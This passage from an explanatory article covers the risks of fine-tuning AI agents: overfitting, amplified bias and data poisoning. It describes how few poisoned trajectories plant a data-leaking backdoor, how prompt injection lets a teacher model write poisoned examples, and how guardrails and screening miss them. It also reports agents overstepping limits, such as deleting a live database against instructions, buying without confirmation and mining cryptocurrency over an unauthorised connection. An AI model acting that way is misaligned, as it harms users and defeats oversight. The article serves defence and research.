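# Risks of fine-tuning AI agents: overfitting, amplified dataset bias and malicious data injection

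## How an agent is fine-tuned, and the three risks

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a smaller, specialised set of examples. Developers use it to fit a general model to one job, and increasingly that job is to act as an agent. An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a browser, database or command line and reading the results before it picks the next step. If a customer asks about a lost parcel, a chatbot writes a reply, while an agent with the right tools can look up the order and issue a refund.

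*From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 108 papers on AI agents and treated fine-tuning as one of three main ways to improve them, along with better prompts and added memory. Its passage on fine-tuning lists three risks: overfitting, amplification of biases in the training data, and "susceptibility to malicious data injection". It adds that fine-tuning requires careful data curation, extensive computing and rigorous validation. The review covers these points in two sentences, without figures or citations, though slightly earlier it cites work by Yang and colleagues on tainted data that trains an agent to do harm in secret. The passage doesn't tell developers how large the risks are or which tests would reveal them.

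Suppose an online shop wants a customer service agent and gives it three tools: one looks up orders, one issues refunds and one escalates suspected fraud to a human investigator. The shop fine-tunes a freely downloadable model on 4,000 recorded conversations. Some come from its own staff, some from a stronger model and some from a public data set.

### From base model to working agent

The developer starts by choosing a base model, whose weights (the numbers that training adjusts) are the starting point for fine-tuning. Developers often download this model from a public repository such as Hugging Face (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025, *Malice in Agentland*).

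The developer next collects trajectories, each of which records what the agent saw and did at each step of one task. In the shop's case, a trajectory might hold the customer's complaint, a call to the order tool, the order record that came back, a refund call, the confirmation and a closing message. *Agent Data Protocol* (Song, Ramaneti and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways to get such records: people demonstrate the task, a language model writes synthetic examples, or the developer records an existing agent at work. Human demonstrations are expensive, synthetic examples are hard to check, and recordings of an existing agent only show what it can already do.

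Song and colleagues also converted 13 public data sets, with 1.3 million trajectories in all, into one format. Models trained on the result scored about 20% better on average than their base models. The total somewhat overstates the supply of realistic training data, because more than a million of the trajectories come from a single synthetic set that averages 1.3 rounds of interaction. The three sets of agents fixing software bugs are much more like real agent work, averaging between 16 and 27 rounds, but together they hold only about 19,000 trajectories.

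Many developers generate the recordings with a teacher model, a stronger model whose trajectories are used to train another. Boisvert and colleagues did this for a simulated shop in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. One model played the service agent, another played the customer, and they ran each of 500 tasks ten times. The researchers kept only the runs that completed the task, which left 4,000 samples, the number used in the example of the invented shop.

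The most common filter discards failed runs. Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a stricter version in *Davinci-Tool*. They reset the simulated environment to its starting state, let the teacher model carry out the task, and accepted the trajectory only if a program confirmed the requested outcome. Song and colleagues instead checked form, such as whether tool calls had a valid format and whether the conversation ended properly.

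Then the developer trains the model, tests it and deploys it. The test should be held-out, meaning that it uses tasks, tools or environments that the developer kept out of training. Yuan and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 30,395 verified trajectories and tested it on a successor to τ-bench. Its success rate rose from 68.7% to 73.7% on retail tasks and from 36.0% to 96.5% on telecom tasks. They also trained the same base model on a much larger public data set. The average over the two domains rose from 52.4% to 77.7%, but retail fell from 68.7% to 65.8%. The drop in retail may be noise. Still, a retailer that looked only at the average would have expected a much better service agent, even though the whole gain came from telecom.

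### The training objective

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce the actions in the recorded trajectories. Write one trajectory as

$$\tau = (x, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_T, o_T)$$

with $a_t$ for the agent's action at step $t$ (its written reasoning and its tool call), $o_t$ for the observation (the result that the tool sent back) and $x$ for the task itself. The model reads the whole thing as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the positions of the tokens that the agent itself wrote. Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise the loss

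$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid y_{<i})$$

which is the standard form that Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, give. In words: at every position where the recorded agent wrote something, take the probability that the model assigns to that token, given everything before it, and push that probability up. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one at 0.9 adds only 0.11.

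The customer's messages and the tool results stay in the sequence as context, but they do not count towards the loss. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, treats this rule as non-negotiable. A model that learns to predict tool results learns to invent them, so the shop's agent would make up an order record instead of looking one up. The loss would keep falling smoothly during training, and the developer would see no warning.

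Zhang and colleagues tested the practice the guide warns against, including tool results in the loss, and found much milder effects. They trained two models on 50,000 command-line trajectories, with and without the tool results in the loss, and tested them on 89 separate tasks. On a single attempt, the smaller model solved about 4.5% of the tasks either way, while the larger one solved 7.9% with the tool results included and 9.2% without them. After a further round of reinforcement learning, the smaller model did better if it had been trained to predict tool results. The larger model trained that way did worse on a single attempt but better when given 16. Neither model appeared to be relying on invented tool results, probably because the software around the agent inserted the real output after every command, so the model didn't need to write its own. Leaving tool results out of the loss is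 still the sensible default, but the danger probably depends on that software more than the guide's wording suggests.

The formula has no term for whether a recorded action was right, fair or safe, and this omission matters most for the three risks. Every token that the agent wrote carries the same weight, whether it belongs to a correct refund, a prejudiced fraud report or an instruction that an attacker slipped in. Quality affects training only through the choice of trajectories, and the usual filter checks whether the task succeeded.

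In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the model trains on its own attempts. It tries a task, a program or another model scores the result, and training makes the actions from high-scoring attempts more likely. Zhang and colleagues used a common variant called group relative policy optimisation, in which the model makes several attempts at the same task (16 in their case) and training favours those that score above the group's average. They scored each attempt as pass or fail. This method is attractive because the agent can discover a route that no recording contains. But the agent can also discover a way to score well that the developer never wanted, so much of the concern shifts from the recordings to the reward. Developers often use both methods, starting with supervised fine-tuning.

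Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) does either kind of training with less computation by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) explains that this avoids the computation needed to update tens of billions of numbers. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning but typically needs a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) about ten times larger.

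### Three causes, and one score that can miss them all

Overfitting means that the model learns features particular to the training data that do not hold in use. It can happen without anyone doing anything wrong. Suppose all 4,000 of the shop's conversations use the same tool names and the same style of order number. The model can lower its loss by memorizing these details, so training does little to teach it the more general skill of reading a tool's description and working out what it does. Overfitting arises during training, but collecting a narrow set of data makes it more likely. A test that uses the same tool names, formats and descriptions as the training data will not reveal the problem, so an agent that scores well can then fail when the shop renames a tool.

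Zhang and colleagues found that supervised training on command-line work raised their smaller model's single-attempt success on command-line tasks from 1.2% to 4.5% but lowered its success on a separate set of code-editing tasks from 3.0% to 1.4%. The larger model improved on both. Because these percentages are so small, they show little more than that a gain on one kind of task can come with a loss on a related one.

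Bias amplification starts with skewed data. If the shop's staff escalated customers from one district more often than equally suspicious customers from elsewhere, the agent learns that difference, because training makes the recorded escalations more probable. The bias is amplified when the difference in the agent's decisions is larger than the difference in the data. This can happen if the deployed agent always takes its most probable action, which can turn a tendency in the data into a fixed rule. The skew enters when the shop collects its data and can grow during both training and use. A success rate does not reveal a gap between two groups because it is an average over all customers. If the shop's answer key comes from the same staff, an unfair escalation may even count as correct.

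Malicious data injection, which most of the literature calls data poisoning, requires an attacker who deliberately places examples in the training data to make the model behave as they want. The attacker usually aims to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue, the trigger, is present. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the threats by whether they arrive before, during or after training. They include a base model that already contains a backdoor, tampered training data, and a tampered LoRA add-on that a developer downloads and merges. Fine-tuning agents adds another route, because a teacher model reads web pages and tool results while it records training examples, and an attacker may control some of those pages or results.

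Malicious data injection shows most clearly how an agent can score well on ordinary tasks and still be compromised. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned a model on shop trajectories, 5% of which contained a planted action that leaks the customer's details. The model's task success rate, the share of legitimate tasks it completes, rose from 22.6% to 43.8%. Its attack success rate, the share of test cases in which it carries out the harmful action, was 100% when the trigger was present. The same trigger text worked 17% of the time on an agent without the poisoned training. A developer who checked only task success would have seen a clear improvement over the base model and had good reason to ship the compromised agent.

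Both figures can be true because of how τ-bench scores conversations. According to *Counsel* (2026), the benchmark compares the final state of the shop's database with a known goal state and checks that the agent told the customer what it had to. If an agent issues the right refund but also sends the customer's address to a stranger, the order database still matches the goal state. The filter that keeps only successful trajectories misses the leak for the same reason, so it lets such records into the training data.

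The review's list is also incomplete. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can weaken a model's trained refusal of harmful requests, even without an attacker or skewed data.

### Why errors cost more when the model acts

A wrong tool call takes effect at once, whereas a wrong sentence usually does harm only if a reader believes it. In the retail part of τ-bench, according to *CAST* (2026), 7 of the 15 tools change records. The benchmark's original paper, *τ-bench* (2024), prints the code of one that exchanges items in a delivered order. It changes the order's status, stores the new items and records the price difference against a payment method. The agent may do this only once per order, so it cannot redo a mistaken exchange. The retail agent's written policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, guards against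 such mistakes by requiring the agent to verify the customer's identity, list the details of any consequential action and wait for an explicit yes. But the policy is an instruction in the agent's prompt, and only testing can show whether the agent still follows it after fine-tuning.

Mistakes also accumulate over a task. Yuan and colleagues' trajectories average about six tool calls. If an agent gets each call right 98% of the time, and errors are independent, it completes six calls without an error only 89% of the time. In practice, errors are often not independent, because a wrong call changes what the agent sees next and may lead it into a situation that no training example covered. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* notes the report's concern that agents' greater autonomy makes it harder for people to intervene before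 a failure causes harm.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) list cases where this has already happened, including Replit's coding assistant deleting a live database despite instructions forbidding it and OpenAI's Operator agent making a purchase without the user's confirmation. They do not trace either failure to fine-tuning. They criticize mean success rates for counting a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as the same failure. When they combined their own reliability measures into one score, they left safety out and treated it as a hard constraint. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well 99% of the time could score well despite doing something catastrophic in the other 1%, which for the shop is 100 customers in every 10,000.

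## Collecting training data without admitting malicious examples

The shop chose the staff who supplied some of its 4,000 conversations, but it knows little about who wrote the public data or what the stronger model read while recording. An attacker who can influence either source can influence how the agent learns to handle customers' details and money.

Most of the direct evidence on this risk comes from *Malice in Agentland*. Boisvert and colleagues planted backdoors in their own agents, measured how little poisoned data this took, and tried to detect it with existing tools. Several later studies tested parts of the problem, and some of their numbers are quite different from those in *Malice in Agentland*.

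### Three routes into the agent

The most direct way to inject malicious examples is to supply the data. An attacker publishes or sells ordinary trajectories mixed with a few that contain a trigger followed by a harmful action, and the developer adds them all to the training set.

An attacker can also publish a base model that already contains a backdoor. Developers download and fine-tune the model because it works well. Checking their fine-tuning data won't help, because that data may be clean. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) found that a backdoor planted in the text used for a model's initial training can survive every later stage of training.

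Malicious examples can enter the training data through the environment in which the teacher model records its trajectories, a route specific to agents. Suppose the shop's teacher has a general web tool and opens a courier's tracking page while handling a lost parcel. An attacker who controls the page has added text that the teacher mistakes for an instruction, a trick known as prompt injection. The teacher sends the customer's details to an outside server, then returns to the task and issues the correct refund. The shop's filter confirms the refund and keeps the trajectory.

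The attacker needs no access to the data set, because the developer's own teacher writes the malicious example. The attacker only has to control something the teacher reads. *Down the rabbit hole of back doors in the AI supply chain*, a plain-language account from ServiceNow, where most of the researchers work, points out that the example enters the data as a valid one because the task still succeeds.

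Quality filters did not keep poisoned data out. For their web experiment, Boisvert and colleagues followed a published method in which hundreds of model-driven explorers browse websites. A second model writes a goal that would explain what each explorer did, and a third ranks the results and keeps those that make sense. Both models let through 1,242 poisoned trajectories, out of about 54,000 samples.

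Agents are already vulnerable to prompt injection without poisoned training, but training on the teacher's mistakes made this agent much more vulnerable. On the web benchmark, the injected text worked on 41% of tasks before the poisoned training and on 92% after it. When an injection fools the teacher once during data collection, the deployed agent learns to repeat the mistake.

Li and colleagues paired attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning and found that a defence designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from the others.

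### How few examples were enough

Boisvert and colleagues used the 4,000 successful τ-bench conversations described earlier and tested the resulting agents on 115 separate retail tasks. For web agents, they started from a public set of about 45,000 samples, each pairing a page with the action taken on it, and tested on 165 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites. In the main experiments, the harmful action was sending the customer's details or the user's goal to an outside server. They then varied the amount of poisoned data from a supplier.

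| Benchmark | Poisoned samples | Share of the data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench retail | 40 | 1% | 0% |
| τ-bench retail | 80 | 2% | 1.0% |
| τ-bench retail | 100 | 2.5% | 97.1% |
| WebArena | 225 | 0.5% | the least that had any effect |
| WebArena | 454 | 1% | 99.1% |

The jump between 80 and 100 samples is startling, but 80 should not be read as a safe level, because the shop threshold could easily fall elsewhere on a second try. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained 161 versions of a command-line agent with different amounts of poisoned data. Near the threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed (the arbitrary starting number that fixes, for instance, the order of the examples). Four runs on the same mixture had attack success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. Their final training losses differed by less than 0.007, so the developer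 would have had no warning from the loss curve either.

Boisvert and colleagues report that the poisoned agents consistently matched cleanly trained ones in task success, which is a slight overstatement. Their 7-billion-parameter model completed 41.7% of retail tasks after clean training and between 35.4% and 39.1% after training on supplier data that was 5%, 25% or 50% poisoned. The 3-billion-parameter model completed 36.8% after clean training and between 29.6% and 34.5% after poisoned training. The poisoned model did worse in all six comparisons, though most of the gaps are small enough to be noise. When trained on data from a compromised environment, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the clean one.

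The gap hardly matters in practice, because the developer has no otherwise identical model trained on clean data to compare with and sees only the improvement over the base model.

Larger models were no safer: with 200 poisoned samples, the attack worked 47% of the time on the 3-billion-parameter model and 99.7% of the time on the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Task success rose with size from 33% to 52%. The backdoor also carried over to tasks outside the training data. The 7-billion-parameter model, trained on retail data that was 5% poisoned, leaked data in 82% of airline tasks when the trigger was present, compared with only 1% for the 3-billion-parameter model.

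An attack that made the agent leave its task and visit an attacker's website was easier to notice. It worked 69% of the time, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks under attack. Ordinary testing therefore has some chance of exposing a harmful action that interferes with the task, provided the trigger comes up during the test. It is less likely to expose a leak, because the agent can leak data and still complete its task.

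### Whether the number or the share matters

If 1% of the data is bad, doubling the clean data does not seem to halve the problem. Developers tend to expect that it will because they think about contamination as a percentage.

The main evidence comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but about 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

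They then repeated the test with fine-tuning, which is closer to the shop's situation. They trained an 8-billion-parameter chat model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The number of poisoned examples determined whether the attack worked, and the amount of clean data made little difference. The same pattern held for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

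Souly and colleagues left open whether their finding applies to agents. *Malice in Agentland* doesn't settle the question, because the data set for each benchmark stayed roughly the same size, so the number and share of poisoned samples rose together. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the poisoned and clean examples independently, and again the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, determined whether the model acquired the backdoor. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples reliably produced it, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and most successful runs used about 1,000 or more.

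So the principle probably holds for agents, but the number of malicious examples needed varies widely. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found that 20 to 50 examples, in data sets of 1,000 to 10,000, were enough to teach chat models the simpler behaviour of agreeing when a trigger accompanied the request. The shop agent needed about 100 and the command-line agent at least 750. These studies differ in the model, the planted behaviour and the training method (*SilentCall* used LoRA, while *Malice in Agentland* updated all the weights in its main experiments). Nobody has worked out which of these differences accounts for the spread, so a developer can't look up a safe number.

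In one case, adding clean data even made things worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, had a model instructed to answer in German write 5,000 lists of numbers. The lists contained no German, and the requests for them all shared one cue. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on these lists alone, never answered ordinary questions in German. After fine-tuning on the same lists mixed with 100,000 normal ones that lacked the cue, the model answered in German 72% of the time when the cue was present and never otherwise.

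Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the task and the cue always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the model has no reason to connect the odd behaviour with the cue in particular. It connects the behaviour with writing number lists instead, and the behaviour doesn't appear in other tasks. Clean lists involve the same task without the behaviour, so when they are included, only the cue can explain it. The study tested chat models and an image classifier rather than agents, and the attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. But the result undermines one tempting check, which is to fine-tune a small test model on a supplier's batch alone and see whether it misbehaves. The batch could pass and still plant a backdoor once the developer mixes it with the rest of the training data.

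A percentage limit would therefore make the shop's data seem safer than it is. If no outside source may supply more than 1% of the data, one source can add 40 samples to a set of 4,000 and 450 to a set of 45,000. In *Malice in Agentland*, 40 samples had no effect on the first benchmark, while 454 were almost always enough for the attack to succeed on the second.

### What screening caught

The obvious remedy is to run a detector over the data before training. Boisvert and colleagues tested four guardrail models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text. Each cell in the table below gives the share of poisoned data that the guardrail caught, followed by its false-positive rate.

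| Guardrail | Supplier data, τ-bench | Supplier data, WebArena | Compromised environment, τ-bench | Compromised environment, WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0.0% / 0.9% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| AprielGuard | 4.3% / 6.3% | 3.2% / 0.6% | 9.7% / 6.5% | 69.3% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.0% / 0.2% | 1.0% / 0.8% | 0.0% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.8% / 51.8% | 7.5% / 9.3% | 20.8% / 50.3% | 6.6% / 6.0% |

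In most results in this table, the detector flagged poisoned and harmless data at about the same rate, which is no better than guessing. The exception is AprielGuard on web pages with injected instructions, where it caught more than two thirds of the poisoned samples with no false alarms. This may be because injected instructions are at least visible in the text. Two of the other guardrails did even worse on injected text than on supplier data, and the researchers think the injection misled the guardrails as well as the teacher.

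GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most malicious content in the shop data, but only because it flagged about half of all the data. The addresses and card details common in shop conversations triggered the guardrail. A detection counted only if the guardrail flagged the turn containing the malicious content, and it usually flagged a harmless turn instead.

If the developer uses the filter anyway and it catches 20.8% of 200 poisoned samples, it removes about 42 and leaves 158, more than the 100 that were enough to plant the backdoor from supplier data. If it also removes half of the 3,800 harmless samples, the poisoned share of the data rises from 5% to nearly 8%. AprielGuard would leave about 380 of the 1,242 poisoned web samples (the paper's figure is 372), which is more than the 225 that first had an effect.

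This result is calculated, and nobody retrained a model on the remaining data to test it. It may also be too pessimistic about the shop data. A developer who discarded every conversation with any flag in it would accidentally remove more of the poisoned ones and might end up near the threshold, but would also lose half of the data.

Guardrails look for toxic or dangerous content, but sending a record to a server isn't toxic or dangerous in itself. It is harmful because the customer never asked for it, which a detector can't determine without reading the conversation. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore built a two-stage screen. A small classifier grades how dangerous each tool call is, and a language model then reads the conversation around the calls graded most dangerous and checks whether the user's request justifies them. On 10,007 tool calls from the conversations used to train their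 poisoned agents, the screen caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the harmless ones. The classifier alone also caught every malicious call, but wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless ones.

The perfect score means less than it seems to, because every malicious call was the same command, repeated in thousands of contexts. The false-positive rate is better evidence because the harmless calls were varied. If the shop's 4,000 conversations contained six calls each, a rate of 1.73% would produce about 415 false alarms, which a person could read through in a few days. The rate was measured on shell commands, though, so it could be quite different for the shop's tools.

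*Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) found that simply asking a language model to look for problems did not work. Claude Haiku read a 1% sample of the transcripts from an agent that was secretly sending users' questions to an outside server. Even with the best prompt, only one of its 22 flags was correct. Llama Guard, a standard content filter, flagged 13 of 409 responses but none of the malicious calls. The researchers expect that a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool calls would have found the malicious ones. This fits the *SilentCall* result and suggests that what the reviewer is asked to look for matters more than who or what does the reviewing.

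Screening can also fail when someone deletes the bad steps and keeps the rest. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on about 1,000 synthetic trajectories, some of which contained hostile actions such as shutting down another agent's process. In a test scenario that tempts the agent to leak confidential information, the leak rate rose from 4.6% to 24.9%. When Dixit removed every hostile action and trained again, the rate was still 24.6%.

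Trajectories written without hostile actions from the start gave a rate of 15.5%, so some of the harm seems to come from how the generating model was told to behave rather than from steps a filter can detect. When a different model wrote the harmless trajectories from the same instructions, the rate was 11.0%. The study covers one model and very few scenarios, and it isn't about backdoors, so these exact rates won't carry over. The results are still a good reason to discard the whole trajectory when one step is bad and to closely check other data from the same source.

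### What later training does to a planted backdoor

Boisvert and colleagues found that further fine-tuning on clean data did not remove the effects of malicious training examples. They started with models trained on heavily poisoned data, 50% of it malicious in the shop setting and 25% in the web setting, and fine-tuned them again on clean examples. After as many as 5,000 clean samples, the attack still worked more than 90% of the time in the shop setting. It worked every time in the web setting, where the clean data was the original data set with the poisoned samples removed.

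The shop result is weaker than it looks. The clean training used a learning rate ten times smaller than the poisoned training had, and only 70 of the clean samples came from the airline tasks on which the researchers tested the agent, so this was a weak test of whether clean training removes the attack. They also tried LoRA with up to 1,000 clean samples, and the attack success rate stayed at 100%, but LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate than the one they used. The web experiment is more convincing. Other methods do better. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) report in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that one kind of defensive fine-tuning erased about 56% of planted backdoors.

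Reinforcement learning didn't help either. Boisvert and colleagues took the 7-billion-parameter shop agent whose training data was 5% poisoned and trained it further on 200 clean tasks, rewarding it only for completing them. After three passes, task success had risen from 35.4% to 45.3%, but the attack success rate had barely changed, from 99.7% to 99.6%. This makes sense, because the trigger never appeared during this training, and an agent that leaked data and then finished the task would have received full reward anyway.

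Lai and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on clean tasks can strengthen a backdoor. They planted one that made the agent call the attacker's server at most 0.2% of the time, then trained the agent on clean tasks. The server returned correct answers, so the rare attempts that used it scored better than the agent's own work, and training reinforced them. After training, the agent called the server on 40% to 98% of the training tasks and on 13% to 30% of unfamiliar ones. This happened with both an open 8-billion-parameter model and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model.

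The two results are compatible, because reinforcement learning strengthens a planted action that raises the reward and leaves alone one that does not affect it. The amplification failed when the earlier poisoning was weaker, at 2% of the data. It also required the agent to have open network access during training, which a developer can remove.

Boisvert and colleagues also tried to detect the compromised base model from its weights. The method, called Watch the Weights, finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model, measures how strongly normal tasks activate them, and flags any new task that falls outside the normal range. It detected every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-bench tasks and all of the harmless WebArena tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to the examples they used to define the normal range, which differed too much from the agent's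 actual work. The method might do well with better examples, but a developer who downloads someone else's model may not have them.

Guardrails on the finished agent did not stop the leaks. The attack still succeeded every time against the shop agent trained in a compromised environment, whichever of two guardrails was used. On the web, one guardrail reduced the attack success rate from 92% to 85%, and the other made no real difference.

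### How far this evidence reaches

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the attack and made sure the trigger was present when they measured attack success. A rate of 100% therefore means that the agent misbehaves whenever the trigger appears. How often that would happen to a real shop depends on whether an attacker gets enough examples into the data, whether the trigger turns up in real use and whether the deployed agent has a tool that can do the damage. None of the studies estimates how likely these conditions are. Souly and colleagues note that infiltrating the contractors who supply fine-tuning data is less clearly practical than tampering with the public web.

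The agents in *Malice in Agentland* are also small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and even the best of them completed only about half of the retail tasks. The Claude Haiku result is some evidence that the problem isn't limited to weak open models. The same study also gives some reason to think that safety training can help. The attacker's server tried to get the agents to repeat a product recommendation. The open model picked up the habit and kept it even when it wasn't calling the server. Claude Haiku refused to copy what it recognised as an advertisement, but it continued to send users' questions to the server.

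There appears to be no publicly documented case of an attacker poisoning the training set of a real agent. However, *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft research post about coding agents, warns that poisoned data sets and model files can lead to an attacker's code running on the victim's machine. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers devoted to poisoning AI systems, and reports that such groups once got a search engine's AI summary to announce that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Spreading misinformation on the public web is very different from planting a backdoor in an agent's training data, but the example shows that many people are willing to try to poison AI systems.

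The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring. A backdoor that leaks data while still completing the task gives its victim little reason to investigate, and very few developers are looking for backdoors.

### A procedure for collecting the data

The evidence supports some precautions much better than others. They are listed below in the order a developer such as the shop would take them, starting before it receives the first trajectory.

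For each trajectory, the shop should record the supplier or person who produced it, the date, the teacher model and its version, the instructions the teacher received, and every website and tool it touched. It should also record where the base model came from and the exact version of the file. Nobody has measured whether such records prevent poisoning, and they can't do so on their own. They help when the shop learns that a supplier or website was compromised and needs to find everything that came from it. Dixit's results support recording the teacher and its instructions, since both affected how the trained model behaved.

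**The teacher should work in an isolated environment.** It should use copies of websites and tools where possible, with made-up customers, and its network connection should reach only approved addresses. This is sensible but untested as a defence against poisoning. In at least one case, network controls caught what other monitoring had missed. Lai and colleagues report that an Alibaba agent, with no attacker involved, opened an unauthorised outside connection during reinforcement learning and diverted computing power to mining cryptocurrency, which firewall alerts revealed.

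If the teacher tries to send data to a strange address and the firewall blocks it, no customer is harmed, but the attempt is still in the trajectory and the student will still learn from it. The shop should discard any trajectory that contains a blocked attempt and find out what the teacher had been reading.

**Tools need repeated vetting.** Inspecting tools before collection starts is worthwhile, but a malicious tool can pass. *Trust No Tool* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 1,753 tasks built around tools that behave almost normally while the agent explores them and become harmful only when the final call meets certain conditions. So the shop also has to check the calls in the recorded trajectories, even for tools that passed the inspection.

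**The shop can cap the number of examples it accepts from any one source.** The experiments on thresholds support setting the cap as a count rather than a percentage, but nobody has tested a cap as a defence. A cap of 40 samples per source would require at least 100 sources to fill a set of 4,000, and *The 'Sure' Trap* found that 40 could be enough for a simple backdoor. One attacker can also pose as several contributors. A cap makes most sense for anonymous or untested contributors. The shop has to rely on review for a large public data set that it can't do without.

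**Reviewing every action that sends data out, changes permissions, deletes records or moves money** has the best experimental support, although the evidence, from *SilentCall*, covers only one malicious command. The shop can start with a short program, which costs much less to run than a language model. The shop's finished agent will have only three tools, none of which sends data to an outside address, so the program can list every tool name and destination in the 4,000 conversations and reject anything that isn't on an approved list. Nobody seems to have tested this check on poisoned trajectories, but it would have exposed the leaks in *Malice in Agentland*, which all relied on a call to an unapproved address.

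A list won't catch the misuse of an approved tool, such as a refund that nobody requested. To catch this, the reviewer has to read the conversation and judge whether the customer's request and the shop's policy justify the action. If not, the shop should drop the whole trajectory, as Dixit's experiment suggests, and examine the others from the same source. It can also run a general guardrail, since AprielGuard caught most of the injected web pages, but a clean result is very weak evidence that a trajectory is safe.

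**The shop can sign and keep each approved version of the data.** A cryptographic signature lets it check that nobody has altered the file since it was reviewed. The shop can do the same for the base model and any LoRA add-ons. Signing is standard practice for software and reasonable here, but no one has measured its effect on poisoning, and it does not detect poisoned data that was already in the file when the shop signed it. Keeping older versions helps the shop recover if poisoned data gets through. If it discovers in June that a courier's tracking page was compromised in March, it can use its records to find the affected conversations, remove them and train again from the original base model. Continuing to train the existing agent on clean data would be cheaper, but in the experiments so far the backdoor usually survived that.

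## Auditing the training data for bias that training can enlarge

If staff treated customers from one district unfairly, the shop's agent can learn to do the same from a data set that passes every security check.

The shop sorts the claims that staff found hard to judge into groups A and B by the customer's district. One such claim might involve a parcel that the courier marked as delivered but the customer never saw. The shop asks reviewers who can't see the addresses how suspicious each claim looks, and they find no difference between the groups. Yet staff escalated 60% of group A's claims to the fraud investigator and 40% of group B's.

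### Reproducing a bias and amplifying it

An agent that escalates 60% and 40% after fine-tuning has reproduced the staff's bias. One that escalates 70% and 30% has amplified it. Write $p_A$ and $p_B$ for the shares of ambiguous claims that staff escalated in the training data, and $q_A$ and $q_B$ for the shares that the agent escalates. Then

$$\text{amplification} = (q_A - q_B) - (p_A - p_B)$$

which is 20 percentage points for the second agent. The distinction matters for the remedy. A reproduced gap comes entirely from the data, while an amplified one comes partly from the training method or the settings, so the shop may be able to shrink it without touching the data.

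The idea comes from image recognition. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained a model to label who was doing what in a photograph. For each activity, they compared the share of men in the training images with the share in the model's predictions. Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training images and 16% in the predictions. Averaged over all activities, the predictions were skewed 5 percentage points further than the training data in the same direction.

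This measure can give the wrong result when one group is larger than the other. *Directional Bias Amplification* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2021) describes an image set with about 2.5 times as many men as women. Most people pictured with an oven were therefore men, even though ovens appeared in a larger share of the pictures of women, so the measure treated ovens as associated with men. When the model associated ovens with women too strongly, the score wrongly showed a reduction in bias. The shop could make the same mistake if two thirds of its customers live in district A, because most escalations will come from there even if staff treat everyone alike.

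Wang and Russakovsky's own measure compares rates within each group instead. For groups $g$ and outcomes $o$, it is

$$\frac{1}{|G||O|}\sum_{g,o} s_{go}\,\big[\hat{P}(o \mid g) - P(o \mid g)\big]$$

where $P$ is the rate in the data, $\hat{P}$ is the rate in the model's decisions, and $s_{go}$ is $+1$ if the outcome is more common in that group than overall and $-1$ otherwise. With two groups and one outcome, it is exactly half of the simple difference defined above, because it averages the two groups' movements instead of adding them.

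*DPA* (2024) found in simulations that this measure stayed at zero whenever the training data was balanced, however biased the model was. The simple difference doesn't have this problem, but it can make a reversed bias look like a large improvement. An agent that turns a 20-point gap against group A into a 20-point gap against group B scores −40. The shop should therefore record both gaps as well as the difference between them.

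An agent with zero amplification can still be unfair. Wang and Russakovsky examined COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and found almost no amplification at nearly every threshold. But among people who did not reoffend, the tool labelled one racial group high-risk much more often than the other. An agent that exactly copied the shop's staff would score zero but still escalate group A too often.

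### How the choice of action widens the gap

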